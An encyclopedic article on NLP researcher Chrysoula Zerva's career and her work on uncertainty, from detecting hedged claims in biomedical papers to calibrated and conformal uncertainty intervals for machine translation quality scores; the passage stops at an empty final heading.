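# Chrysoula Zerva: career and research on uncertainty in language technology

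## Education, posts and collaborators

Chrysoula (Chryssa) Zerva is an assistant professor of artificial intelligence at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and a researcher at the Lisbon branch of Instituto de Telecomunicações, a Portuguese research institute. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language, and focuses on uncertainty. She first worked on detecting the doubt that scientists express when reporting findings. Since 2021 she has mostly studied how far to trust the output of language systems, with machine translation as the main test case.

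Zerva's fullest dated CV is on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese platform for researchers' records. Its outdated summary still describes her as a postdoctoral researcher, but its entries list the assistant professorship as current from 1 August 2023. The biographies for three talks she gave in 2024 agree with the entries, including the one in *Uncertainty in NLP* (2024), a seminar notice from Archimedes, a Greek AI research unit.

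### Athens, Lausanne and Manchester

Zerva studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from 2006 to July 2012. Her thesis was on identifying noun entities in text and enriching the text using the Semantic Web, a set of standards for publishing machine-readable data. She then took a master's degree in computer science at École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, finishing in July 2014 with a thesis on "recycling" named-entity taggers, which are programs that mark the names of people, places, organisations and the like. Training a tagger normally takes text labelled by hand, which is scarce outside a few languages and genres. Her thesis turned to parallel corpora, which are collections of texts paired with their translations. The rough idea is that when an existing tagger finds a name in one text, the matching words in its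 translation can be labelled without manual work.

In October 2014 Zerva moved to the University of Manchester for a doctorate under Sophia Ananiadou in text mining, the automatic extraction of facts from large collections of documents. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for the doctorate under a project title close to the theme of her master's thesis: the unsupervised adaptation of information extraction. By the time she finished in February 2019, the subject had shifted to statements that an author makes with reservations, and the thesis was called *Automatic Identification of Textual Uncertainty*.

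Ananiadou directs the National Centre for Text Mining (NaCTeM), the Manchester group in which Zerva worked. Her profile at the University of Manchester, which hosts the centre, describes it as the only one of its type in the world. NaCTeM builds text-mining tools and services, and its projects cover subjects including clinical trials, biomedical pathways and the history of medicine. In November 2026 it was advertising three doctoral studentships under Ananiadou in trustworthy and agentic AI.

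Zerva held two appointments that overlapped with the end of her doctorate. From September 2017 to December 2019 she was a visiting researcher at the artificial intelligence centre of AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Ananiadou holds a fellowship at the same centre, according to Archimedes' short biography *Sophia Ananiadou*, which is probably how the connection came about. In November 2018 Zerva began a one-year EPSRC doctoral prize fellowship on fake health news. She aimed to rank the credibility of health articles by comparing them with the scientific literature, which requires a system to find the passage in a paper that supports or undercuts a claim. Her group won the best-system award in CL-SciSumm 2019, a competition on the closely related task of finding the text in a cited paper that a citation refers to.

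Zerva then held a postdoctoral post at Manchester from 15 November 2019 to the end of 2020. She and her colleagues there later published a search system for the COVID-19 literature, and they continued to collaborate after she moved to Portugal. NaCTeM's list of her papers, *Publikationen von Zerva, C*, includes two from 2025, one of them on summarising cardiovascular articles while accounting for factual accuracy and uncertainty.

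### Lisbon: DeepSPIN, ELLIS and UTTER

Zerva joined Instituto de Telecomunicações on 16 February 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher on DeepSPIN, a project that André Martins led with European Research Council funding. The name stands for deep structured prediction in natural language processing. Structured prediction means predicting an output whose parts depend on one another. In translation, for example, a plural subject constrains its verb, so a system cannot choose each word separately. Martins, Peters, Zerva and colleagues (2022) write in *DeepSPIN* that the project aimed to improve quality, interpretability and data-efficiency, with special emphasis on machine translation and quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without comparing it with a human reference translation.

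At Manchester, Zerva had studied the uncertainty that writers expressed, mostly in scientific papers. In Lisbon she turned to machine-generated text and studied uncertainty about the output itself or about another system's score for it. One of her closest collaborators in these years was Taisiya Glushkova, a doctoral student she co-supervised until April 2024, who worked on uncertainty and robustness in the evaluation of machine translation. Zerva taught on a master's course in machine learning at Instituto Superior Técnico in autumn 2021 and joined its computer engineering department as assistant professor in August 2023. Ciência Vitae also lists a Google-funded grant in her name that runs until February 2027.

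She belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of research groups. Its Lisbon unit, LUMLIS, connects researchers from several local institutes. In 2026 the unit arranged to host the network's doctoral symposium, a four-day July meeting for PhD students and postdocs, at Instituto Superior Técnico. The unit also reports on large joint projects such as EuroLLM-22B, an open language model for all 24 official EU languages. It says it has close ties with Priberam, a Portuguese search and language-technology firm, and with the translation company Unbabel.

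UTTER (Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality) was an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. Extended reality covers virtual and augmented reality, where people might need translation that keeps up with a conversation. Zerva led the work on adaptable and context-aware models, according to the Archimedes notice. A context-aware translation system also uses the sentences before the one it is translating. Her 2023 paper with Honda and Fernandes is on English-Japanese business dialogues, where context matters because Japanese speakers choose polite forms according to who is talking to whom, and a single English sentence often doesn't show this.

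### The Center for Responsible AI and Unbabel

The largest project on her record is the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese consortium of companies and research institutes. She is listed as its co-principal investigator at Instituto de Telecomunicações from October 2021 to the end of December 2025. Because the consortium involves two dozen organisations, the title most likely refers to her institute's share of the research. Two other Lisbon researchers, Martins and Helena Moniz, joined the Executive Board, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's announcement, *Técnico joins Consortium in Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

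The public money comes from the Recovery and Resilience Plan, Portugal's programme under the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. Henriques, Farinha and colleagues (2024), in *The Center for Responsible AI Project*, put the total approved investment at around €78 million. The Portuguese State's *Center for Responsible AI* project sheet shows €51.49 million in non-refundable funding, of which the state had paid out €42.71 million by 19 May 2026. The partners presumably cover the difference between the grant and the total investment.

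Henriques and colleagues name ten start-ups, including Unbabel, Priberam, the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the digital health company Sword Health. They also name eight research centres (including both of Zerva's institutions), a law firm and five large organisations from health care, tourism and retail, such as the drug maker BIAL and the retailer SONAE. The work has two streams. In "product pods", a start-up brings a problem from its market to a research centre, and a larger partner tries out the result. One of Unbabel's pods worked on translating high-risk content, where critical errors are not tolerable. The other stream is research without an immediate product, in areas including explainable AI, privacy and multilingual conversation. By mid-2024 the Center had 18 pods, more than 20 papers and 40 doctoral and master's theses in progress. These counts come from the Center's own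 staff and measure activity, so it is hard to tell from them whether the products became more trustworthy.

The Center was due to finish on 31 December 2025, the date on Zerva's record, but the state's project sheet later gave 30 June 2026 as the expected end. Unbabel led the consortium from the start. Its founder, Vasco Pedro, said in a court filing that Sword Health has since replaced it, according to Jornal Económico's *Fundador e investidor na Unbabel querem impugnar crédito de 1,3 milhões* (2026). Pedro added that the projects were mostly complete or well advanced when Unbabel became insolvent. He had an interest in saying so, because he was contesting a €1.3 million claim by the agency that manages part of the funds and feared that the tax authorities might pursue him personally. The Center was still operating in October 2026, when Jornal de Negócios' *Criar um organismo internacional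 para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026) reported the views of Paulo Dimas, the Center's chief executive, on international oversight of AI. It is unclear what has funded the Center since June.

Zerva is connected to Unbabel through her co-authors. Henriques and colleagues list Martins and Catarina Farinha, who has written several papers with Zerva, as affiliated with the company. From 2021 onwards, Zerva was part of joint teams from Instituto Superior Técnico and Unbabel that entered the annual competitions in translation evaluation. Several of her papers with Unbabel co-authors build on COMET, the company's neural metric, which is trained on human quality judgements to score translations. Her CV lists no post at Unbabel, so she is accurately described as a collaborator, not an employee.

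Unbabel was founded in 2013 and sold translation that combined AI with human editors. In August 2025 the American translation group TransPerfect (2025) announced that it had acquired Unbabel, along with COMET and the language model TowerLLM. The Portuguese company was declared insolvent on 10 March 2026, and on 2 July its creditors voted to close and liquidate it, with debts of about €15.5 million according to RTP's *Fundador e investidor na Unbabel querem impugnar crédito de 1,3 milhões* (2026). TransPerfect did not specify in its announcement which legal entities it was buying, so the exact relation between the purchase and the insolvent company is uncertain. Most likely, TransPerfect owns the technology and the company remaining in Lisbon is in liquidation.

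### Two meanings of "uncertainty"

The word "uncertainty" covers two different things in Zerva's publications, and they are easy to confuse because both come up in connection with text.

Textual uncertainty is doubt that an author expresses in words. A biologist who writes "X may regulate Y" signals that the evidence is incomplete. Model uncertainty is the degree of doubt that a model assigns, or should assign, to its own output. For example, a translation system might produce a fluent sentence when two quite different sentences were almost as probable. Model uncertainty can be low even when textual uncertainty is high, as when a program that looks for hedged statements assigns a 99% probability that "X may regulate Y" expresses doubt.

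Most of her work since the move to Lisbon concerns uncertainty in models' predictions. Her abstract for a 2024 talk in the *AI-Fun with ELLIS Seminar* at her old university, the University of Manchester, explains that models do not always "know what they don't know" and can produce convincing but made-up answers. She proposes uncertainty quantification, which means attaching a number, an interval or a set of alternatives to a prediction to show how far to trust it. For example, a system that scores a translation at 70 out of 100 might also give a range of 60 to 80, within which a human rater's score would probably fall.

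Anyone can attach a number, of course, and the number may be wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. If one collects all the answers to which a calibrated system assigned 80% confidence, about 80% of them turn out to be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

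A system that is right 70% of the time overall and reports 70% confidence in every answer satisfies the equation, but it doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. A good confidence estimate therefore has to vary with the difficulty of the case as well as be calibrated.

The source of a model's uncertainty also matters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. The English sentence "Are you ready?" can be translated into French with *tu* or *vous*, and a system that sees only this sentence cannot determine which the speaker would use, however many translations it was trained on. The preceding dialogue might resolve the ambiguity, but that is extra information about this one case, not more training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. A system trained on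 news articles will be unreliable on medicine leaflets, and training it on a few thousand leaflets should help.

In practice, a single confidence score usually mixes the two sources of uncertainty. In her Manchester abstract, Zerva named these multiple sources as one of the challenges, along with commercial models, many of which are black boxes whose internal parameters outside researchers cannot inspect. She started from the same restriction in a talk in March 2024 (date from Priberam's *Exploring uncertainty in MT tasks with Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Her abstract for the talk, in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Priberam Machine Learning Lunch Seminar*, presents conformal prediction as a method that can work from the outside, without retraining the model. Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into intervals or sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

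## Detecting an author's doubt in scientific text

Biologists use pathway models, which are maps of how genes, proteins and other molecules act on one another in a cell. Curators maintain these maps largely by hand, and the literature is too big for them to read, so they use text mining to collect the passages that mention each interaction. Zerva's doctoral thesis dealt with a weakness in text-mining software, which treats guesses and findings alike. "X regulates Y" and "X may regulate Y" both count as evidence for the same link on the map. In Pathway Studio, a commercial collection of pathway models, the only confidence measure for an interaction was the number of supporting publications, capped at three. An interaction could therefore get the top score from three papers that only speculated about it.

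Zerva, Batista-Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Using uncertainty to link and rank evidence from biomedical literature for model curation*, proposed a score that also reflects how sure writers sounded when reporting an interaction. The system classifies each mention of the interaction by whether it expresses doubt, then combines the results into one number.

### From a hedge to an uncertain event

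The system works on events, which are structured records of interactions stated in text. Each event is built around a trigger word, such as "inhibits" in "A inhibits B". Most earlier work had looked for doubt in whole sentences, or in the part of a sentence governed by a hedge (a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "possibly" or "likely"). That is too coarse when one sentence contains several events. In one of the paper's examples, "may" makes the event around "modulate" uncertain. The same sentence mentions metabolism and the inhibition of the enzyme COX-2, and the author doubts neither, even though "metabolism" falls within the part of the sentence that "may" governs.

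To tell these cases apart, the system uses a dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words. A single link joins "may" to "modulate", while the paths from "may" to the other triggers are longer. Given training sentences in which people have marked the uncertain events, the system learns rules as follows:

1. It finds a hedge and follows the grammatical links from it to the trigger of an uncertain event.
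2. It stores the path as a candidate rule, made up of the hedge, the type of each link and any word in between.
3. It drops paths that are longer than two links or that pass through the trigger of another event.
4. It ranks the rest by "interest", a statistic from shopping-basket analysis that compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance, and keeps the best.

The rules are too imprecise to use alone. On one of the two test collections, they caught every uncertain event, but 58% of the events they flagged were false alarms. Zerva and colleagues therefore used the rules as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that trains many decision trees and takes the majority answer. The forest also receives information about the sentence's vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and it learns from the data how much weight to give each rule.

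### Test scores

The first test collection, GENIA-MK, contains 1,000 biomedical abstracts with 36,858 events. Its labels, which include how certain the author was, come from *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation* by Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues. Zerva and colleagues counted 8.1% of the events as uncertain. A program that called every event certain would be right about 92% of the time without finding any uncertain ones, so they reported the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged events that really are uncertain) and recall (the share of uncertain events that the system flags). The second collection merges five datasets from the BioNLP shared tasks, a series of competitions in biomedical text mining.

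They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth has served as the test set. The F-scores were:

| Version of the system | GENIA-MK | BioNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest without rules | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rules alone | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Random forest with rules as inputs | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Same, with a list of hedges from news text | 0.84 | 0.58 |
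| Same, without a ready-made list of hedges | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The best earlier results they cite are 0.52, 0.40 and 0.37 for BioNLP, on three separate tracks of the 2011 competition, and 0.67 and 0.68 for GENIA-MK, on two degrees of speculation. The real improvement is probably smaller than it looks from these scores, because telling two degrees of doubt apart is harder than spotting doubt, and results on separate tracks aren't directly comparable with results on a merged collection. A year later, in *Paths for Uncertainty*, Zerva and Ananiadou (2018) cited an older system that had scored above 0.80 on a three-level version of the GENIA-MK task. The main list of 60 hedges also came partly from the test collections, so the system was built with some information from the data it was tested on.

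These scores are now dated, and a developer today would more likely fine-tune a pretrained language model on labelled examples, or describe the task to a large model in a prompt, than design the inputs by hand. Pattern matching is still used, for example in *UnScientify* (2023), which looks for scientific uncertainty sentence by sentence in full papers. One advantage is that a reader can see exactly which words triggered the label.

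### Combining statements by several authors

Some interactions in the leukaemia pathway that Zerva and colleagues studied have more than 100 supporting passages, and the authors differ in how sure they sound. To merge them, the team used subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic developed by Audun Jøsang that keeps a lack of evidence separate from belief. Each passage becomes an opinion $\omega = (b, d, u, \alpha)$. Here $b$ is the belief that the interaction is real, $d$ is the belief that it is not, $u$ is the belief left uncommitted, and $\alpha$ is the probability one would assume without any evidence. The opinion yields a single score $E$:

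$$b + d + u = 1, \qquad E = b + \alpha u.$$

For $N$ independent passages, the fused belief and uncertainty are

$$b = \frac{\sum_i b_i \prod_{j \neq i} u_j}{D}, \qquad u = \frac{\prod_i u_i}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_i \prod_{j \neq i} u_j - (N-1)\prod_i u_i.$$

Zerva and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They gave a hedged passage $b = 0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, and a plain statement $b = 1$ and $u = 0$. One hedged passage scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. For two hedged passages, $D = 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so $b = 0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$ and $u = 0.25/0.75 \approx 0.33$, and the score rises to about 0.83. Nine hedged passages reach 0.95. The higher score makes sense if nine groups each came to suspect the interaction from their own data, but much less if eight of them were repeating the first group's guess. Zerva and colleagues left such dependent statements for later work.

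If one author states the interaction plainly and another hedges, the formula gives $b = 1$ and $u = 0$, so the hedge has no effect. With two plain statements and one hedge, every product is zero and the formula gives no result. van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, pointed out this error in the formula's original source, and the version printed in the 2017 paper has the same condition. They correct it by ignoring the doubtful opinions whenever at least one opinion contains no doubt. With this correction, a single plain statement gives an interaction the maximum score, so the method can only rank interactions that every author hedges. The yes-or-no labels are the main cause, because in subjective logic $u = 0$ stands for infinite evidence, which no single sentence in a paper provides.

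### What the domain experts found

Seven experts checked the system's labels on 260 passages about 72 interactions in the leukaemia pathway. Against their verdicts, the system's precision averaged 0.89 and its recall 0.70. In most disagreements, the experts saw doubt in passages that the system had labelled certain. They saw the system's label before giving their own verdict, which probably raised their agreement with the system. Zerva and colleagues planted ten obviously wrong labels to check that the experts were paying attention, but this wouldn't reveal whether they deferred to the system on borderline cases. The experts also differed among themselves, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.65.

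The second test used a network around the Ras gene, which plays a central role in many cancers, and papers on melanoma. Two experts rated 392 passages from 1 (most uncertain) to 5 (most certain). Their ratings matched on only 43% of the passages, but differed by more than one point on just 8%. The system's yes-or-no labels fitted this scale poorly, with an F-score of 0.50 at the best cut-off.

The scores for whole interactions looked better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's score differed from the experts' average by 0.13. When Zerva and colleagues fed each expert's own passage ratings into the formula, the difference fell to 0.06 for one expert and 0.09 for the other. They concluded that subjective logic approximates how people weigh several statements. That's plausible, but the test was easy. Both experts rated most passages 4 or 5, which is 0.8 or 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the ratings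 for interactions clustered similarly, a program that scored every interaction 0.9 would have done about as well as the system.

### One class for every degree of doubt

The 2017 system labels both "X probably regulates Y" and "we investigated whether X regulates Y" as uncertain and assigns each a belief of 0.5, even though the second is no evidence for the interaction. Zerva and colleagues acknowledged that some hedges are stronger than others, but researchers had no standard way of sorting them, and different collections used different labels. Zerva and Ananiadou gave a more specific reason for using a single class, citing a 2007 study by Victoria Rubin in which annotators choosing among five levels of certainty agreed too rarely for the labels to be usable.

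The two experts often chose different numbers in the Ras ratings, but the numbers were seldom far apart. An average rating might therefore have preserved information that a yes-or-no label discards. Zerva and colleagues named a finer scale as a goal for future work.

### News, citations and negation

The 2018 study tested whether the method carries over to news. It used 600 articles with 5,349 events, and counted an event as uncertain if the article did not assert it outright, described it only in general terms or took a subjective attitude towards it. The F-score on this combined definition was 0.71, against 0.88 for biomedical abstracts. It was only 0.62 for judging whether the article asserts the event. Grammar seems to explain much of the gap. In the abstracts, more than half of the hedges link directly to the trigger, and paths of up to three links cover 85% of cases. In news, covering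 the same share requires paths of up to seven links, so rules that stop at two links miss many hedges. Journalists' hedges are also longer and more colloquial.

Another plan from 2017 was to follow doubt through citations, since a later paper may restate a cautious claim as fact. To check this, a program must first find the cited passage, and Zerva's team won at CL-SciSumm 2019 on that task. The team fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether a sentence in the cited paper matches the citing sentence. Her teammates were Minh-Quoc Nghiem, Nhung Nguyen and Ananiadou, according to LaLIST's *NaCTeM announced as the winners of NLP challenge on scholarly discourse* (2019). The organisers, Chandrasekaran, Yasunaga and colleagues (2019), ranked the Manchester system first of nine on this task in *Overview and Results*, with an F-score of 0.126 against 0.124 for the runner-up. Even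 the winning system was far from accurate enough to trace claims from paper to paper without human checking.

Negation can combine with a hedge, as in "X may not regulate Y". Jake Vasilakes, then a doctoral student at Manchester, led a 2022 paper with Zerva, Makoto Miwa and Ananiadou called *Learning Disentangled Representations of Negation and Uncertainty*. They used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the sentence from them. They aimed to store negation, uncertainty and content in separate parts of that list, so that one could change without affecting the others. Training the network with labels for negation and uncertainty was enough to separate them well, and adding training objectives that discourage overlap improved the results further.

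### Subjective Logic Encodings

Subjective logic returned in Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, but this time the doubt belongs to the people who label training data. Developers usually reduce several annotators' answers to one "correct" label, often by majority vote. Vasilakes and colleagues instead treat each answer as an opinion. An annotator who chooses label A with uncertainty 0.2 contributes $b_A = 0.8$ and $u = 0.2$. The method then multiplies the belief by the annotator's reliability $R$ and moves the remainder into uncertainty:

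$$\hat{b}_k = R\,b_k, \qquad \hat{u} = 1 - R\sum_k b_k.$$

With $R = 0.5$, the opinion becomes $b_A = 0.4$ and $u = 0.6$. Fusing it with an identical opinion gives $b_A \approx 0.57$ and $u \approx 0.43$. If the second annotator chooses B instead, the uncertainty is still about 0.43, but each label gets a belief of about 0.29. The fused opinion therefore distinguishes disagreement between annotators from a shortage of good evidence, which a simple vote count cannot do. A neural network then learns to predict the beliefs and the uncertainty together.

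Vasilakes and colleagues first simulated ten annotators and tested how well the fused answers recovered the true labels. When reliability was low and confidence varied, their method reached an average F-score of 0.61, against 0.19 for majority voting. A large lead is unsurprising, because the method could use each simulated annotator's reliability and confidence, which voting ignores. Once they filtered out the least reliable annotators, their method scored 0.83 and majority voting 0.80.

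Results on real data were mixed. Among methods trained on several annotators' labels, their method came first on sentences about medical causes and treatments, but by only 0.757 to 0.756. It came last on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 0.588 against 0.611 for the best method. None of the four real datasets records confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so the method's distinctive combination of all three has been tested only in simulation.

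## Measuring the reliability of translation scores

Annotators also disagree about translations, and automatic translation metrics are trained on their ratings. COMET, the Unbabel metric behind most of Zerva's work on evaluation, takes as input the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation. A pretrained multilingual language model turns the texts into lists of numbers, and further network layers combine these into one score. The ratings in most of the experiments below are direct assessments, in which a rater gives the whole sentence one mark. Researchers rescale the marks for each rater, so that 0 is the rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

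Translation scores work fairly well for comparing whole systems, but they are often wrong about single sentences. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that translated "That's not going to work" into Russian words meaning roughly "that's not willing to work". The human rating was −0.815, but COMET gave the translation 0.586, and a user who sees only that number has no reason to doubt it. The paper's version of COMET gave 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which includes the human rating. For a better translation of the same sentence, the interval was much narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374.

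The data come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions called shared tasks. In the metrics task, teams submit programs that score translations, and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings. Zerva's joint teams with Unbabel entered it in 2021 and 2022. In the quality estimation task, programs must score translations without a reference, as a company must when deciding whether a new translation is good enough to publish. The joint entry to that task in 2022 was CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs only the source and the translation. Zerva was also an organiser of the task.

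### Estimating the spread of scores

Glushkova and colleagues scored each translation several times with slightly different networks and measured how much the scores varied. They compared two ways of doing this.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, normally only during training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any of them. The team left it on while scoring, with a 10% chance of switching off each unit, and ran every translation through the model 100 times. A deep ensemble consists of separate models that start training from different random values. The team used five, and each scored every translation once.

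Either way, the mean of the scores, $\hat\mu$, becomes the prediction and their variance, $\hat\sigma^2$, measures the uncertainty. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is $\hat\mu \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma$. The raw variance depended a lot on settings such as the dropout rate, so the team replaced it with $a\hat\sigma^2 + b$ and chose $a$ and $b$ on held-out data to minimise the calibration error. The calibration error is the average gap, over 100 confidence levels, between the stated level and the share of human ratings that fall inside the interval.

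On nine language pairs from WMT 2020, Monte Carlo dropout had calibration errors between 0.011 and 0.024, compared with 0.028 to 0.090 for a baseline that gives every translation the same variance. The team also measured the correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the size of the error. With dropout, the correlation was weak, ranging from 0.015 for English–Tamil to 0.284 for English–German. It was higher on MQM (multidimensional quality metrics) ratings, for which annotators mark each error and its severity, at 0.409 for English–German and 0.309 for Chinese–English. Noise in the direct assessments probably explains part of the difference, since no method can predict random variation in scores.

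Even a modest correlation can help a company decide which translations to send to a human editor. Glushkova and colleagues tried to find the worst 2% of English–German translations, using another system's translation in place of a human reference. Ranking translations by the probability that their quality fell below a threshold caught more of the worst ones than ranking by the score alone, except in very short lists, where the two methods were about equal.

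### Training COMET to predict its own uncertainty

Scoring every translation 100 times is slow, and training five models takes a lot of compute. The spread also mixes aleatoric uncertainty, such as that from a poor reference, with epistemic uncertainty, such as that from an unfamiliar subject. In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022), Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues instead trained COMET to output an uncertainty estimate directly.

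Their simplest method, heteroscedastic regression, adds a second output to the network, so that it predicts a variance as well as a score. For a human rating $q^*$ and a predicted variance $v$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12\left(\frac{(q^*-\hat\mu)^2}{v} + \ln v\right).$$

A larger variance shrinks the first term, which penalizes error, but increases the second term. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. If the score is off by 1, the loss is 0.5 with a variance of 1, about 1.2 with a variance of 10 and about 3.8 with a variance of 0.1. The error isn't known when the network makes a prediction, so the network has to learn which kinds of input tend to come with large errors.

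Where several people rated the same translation, their disagreement gives a more direct measure of noise. The network can then learn to predict both the mean $\mu^*$ and the variance $v^*$ of their ratings. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \frac12\left(\frac{v^* + (\mu^*-\hat\mu)^2}{v} - 1 - \ln\frac{v^*}{v}\right).$$

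Few translations have more than one rating, so the team could test this only on a small scale.

Direct uncertainty prediction uses two models. An ordinary COMET model scores translations that were not in its training data, and a second model learns to predict the size of the first model's errors, $|\hat q - q^*|$. Zerva and colleagues use this method to target epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't isolate that uncertainty because the errors also contain noise from the human ratings.

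They also combined heteroscedastic regression with Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the 100 scores represents epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the 100 predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the sum of the two.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error for 16 language pairs with direct assessments (WMT 2020) and three with MQM ratings (WMT 2021).

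| Method | Direct assessments | MQM | Runs per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 | 5 (one per model) |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.177 | 0.307 | 1 |
| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 | 100 |
| KL divergence | not tested | 0.296 | 1 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 0.182 | 0.285 | 2 (one per model) |

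On the MQM ratings, the new methods are clearly better, and a single run of heteroscedastic regression does about as well as 100 runs with dropout. The results on the direct assessments are less clear, because much of heteroscedastic regression's lead comes from English–Chinese, where its correlation was 0.728 against 0.083 for Monte Carlo dropout. It did worse than dropout on five of the other six pairs out of English. Without English–Chinese, the two averages are roughly 0.13 and 0.11. The combined method beat plain dropout on every pair but needs 100 runs, so on this data one method reduces computation and another provides most of the gain in accuracy.

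Two further tests checked whether the methods respond to the right kind of uncertainty. To test aleatoric uncertainty, the team used English–German sentences that each had a good and a bad reference, differing by at least two major errors. The uncertainty estimate should be higher with the bad reference, and it was much more often so for heteroscedastic regression and the KL method than for dropout, ensembles or direct uncertainty prediction. To test epistemic uncertainty, the team compared English–Russian news, which was familiar to the models, with TED talks, which were not. Direct uncertainty prediction correctly gave higher uncertainty for the talks. Heteroscedastic regression gave about the same for both, while dropout and ensembles gave lower uncertainty for the talks, which would have led users to trust the scores more on unfamiliar text.

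### Correcting the intervals with conformal prediction

The papers from 2021 and 2022 averaged calibration over all confidence levels, but someone who asks for 90% intervals needs to know their coverage, the share that contain the human rating. Zerva and Martins measured coverage in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) and found that most methods gave intervals that were too narrow, in some cases drastically. They corrected the intervals with split conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set of human-rated translations not used to train the model. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024.

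For each calibration item $x$ with human rating $y$, the method computes a non-conformity score, which compares the error with the uncertainty estimate:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-\hat y(x)|}{\delta(x)}.$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted rating and $\delta(x)$ is half the width of the original interval. A score above 1 means that the rating fell outside the interval. With $n$ calibration items and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the corrected interval for a new translation is

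$$\big[\hat y(x)-\hat q\,\delta(x),\ \ \hat y(x)+\hat q\,\delta(x)\big].$$

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration items and the allowed error is 10%. Then $1001 \times 0.9 = 900.9$, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 1.8, every interval becomes 1.8 times as wide. A translation with a prediction of 0.4 and $\delta = 0.5$ gets the interval $0.4 \pm 0.9$, from −0.5 to 1.3.

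The coverage theorem, due to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, states that

$$1-\alpha \ \le\ P\big(y \text{ lies in the interval}\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of ratings, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new translation's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1001, or just over 90%. (The upper bound also assumes that no two scores are equal.) The guarantee still holds if the uncertainty estimate is poor, but the intervals are wider than they need to be.

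Zerva and Martins trained COMET on WMT data from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on the 16 language pairs of WMT 2020, seven out of English and nine into it. They drew the calibration set at random from the 2020 data and repeated this ten times. Besides the earlier methods, they tried quantile regression, which learns the lower and upper ends of the interval without assuming a normal distribution. Their preprint gives the following averages for a 90% target:

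| Method | Coverage before | After ordinary calibration | After conformal prediction | Threshold $\hat q$ | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.01 | 2.63 |
| Deep ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 7.06 | 3.07 |
| Quantile regression (symmetric) | 78.7% | 69.0% | 90.5% | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.31 | 2.30 |
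| Direct uncertainty prediction | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.14 | 2.49 |

Monte Carlo dropout needed intervals eight times as wide as its raw ones, while direct uncertainty prediction was nearly right from the start.

The figures for ordinary calibration, which rescales the variance as in the 2021 paper, look too low. If 90% intervals cover only 66.6% of the ratings, the narrower intervals for levels between 67% and 90% can't cover more than that, so the calibration error must be at least 0.027. The 2022 paper reports 0.016 for dropout on the same WMT 2020 data. The rescaling must have fitted worse in 2023, so the table probably exaggerates the advantage of conformal prediction over careful ordinary calibration, although ordinary calibration still offers no guarantee.

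The corrected intervals are also very wide. If ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an interval about 3.3 wide would contain 90% of them without any metric. The best method reduces this to 2.3, which is some help for spotting clearly good or bad translations but leaves a lot of doubt about most sentences.

### Failures that the average hides

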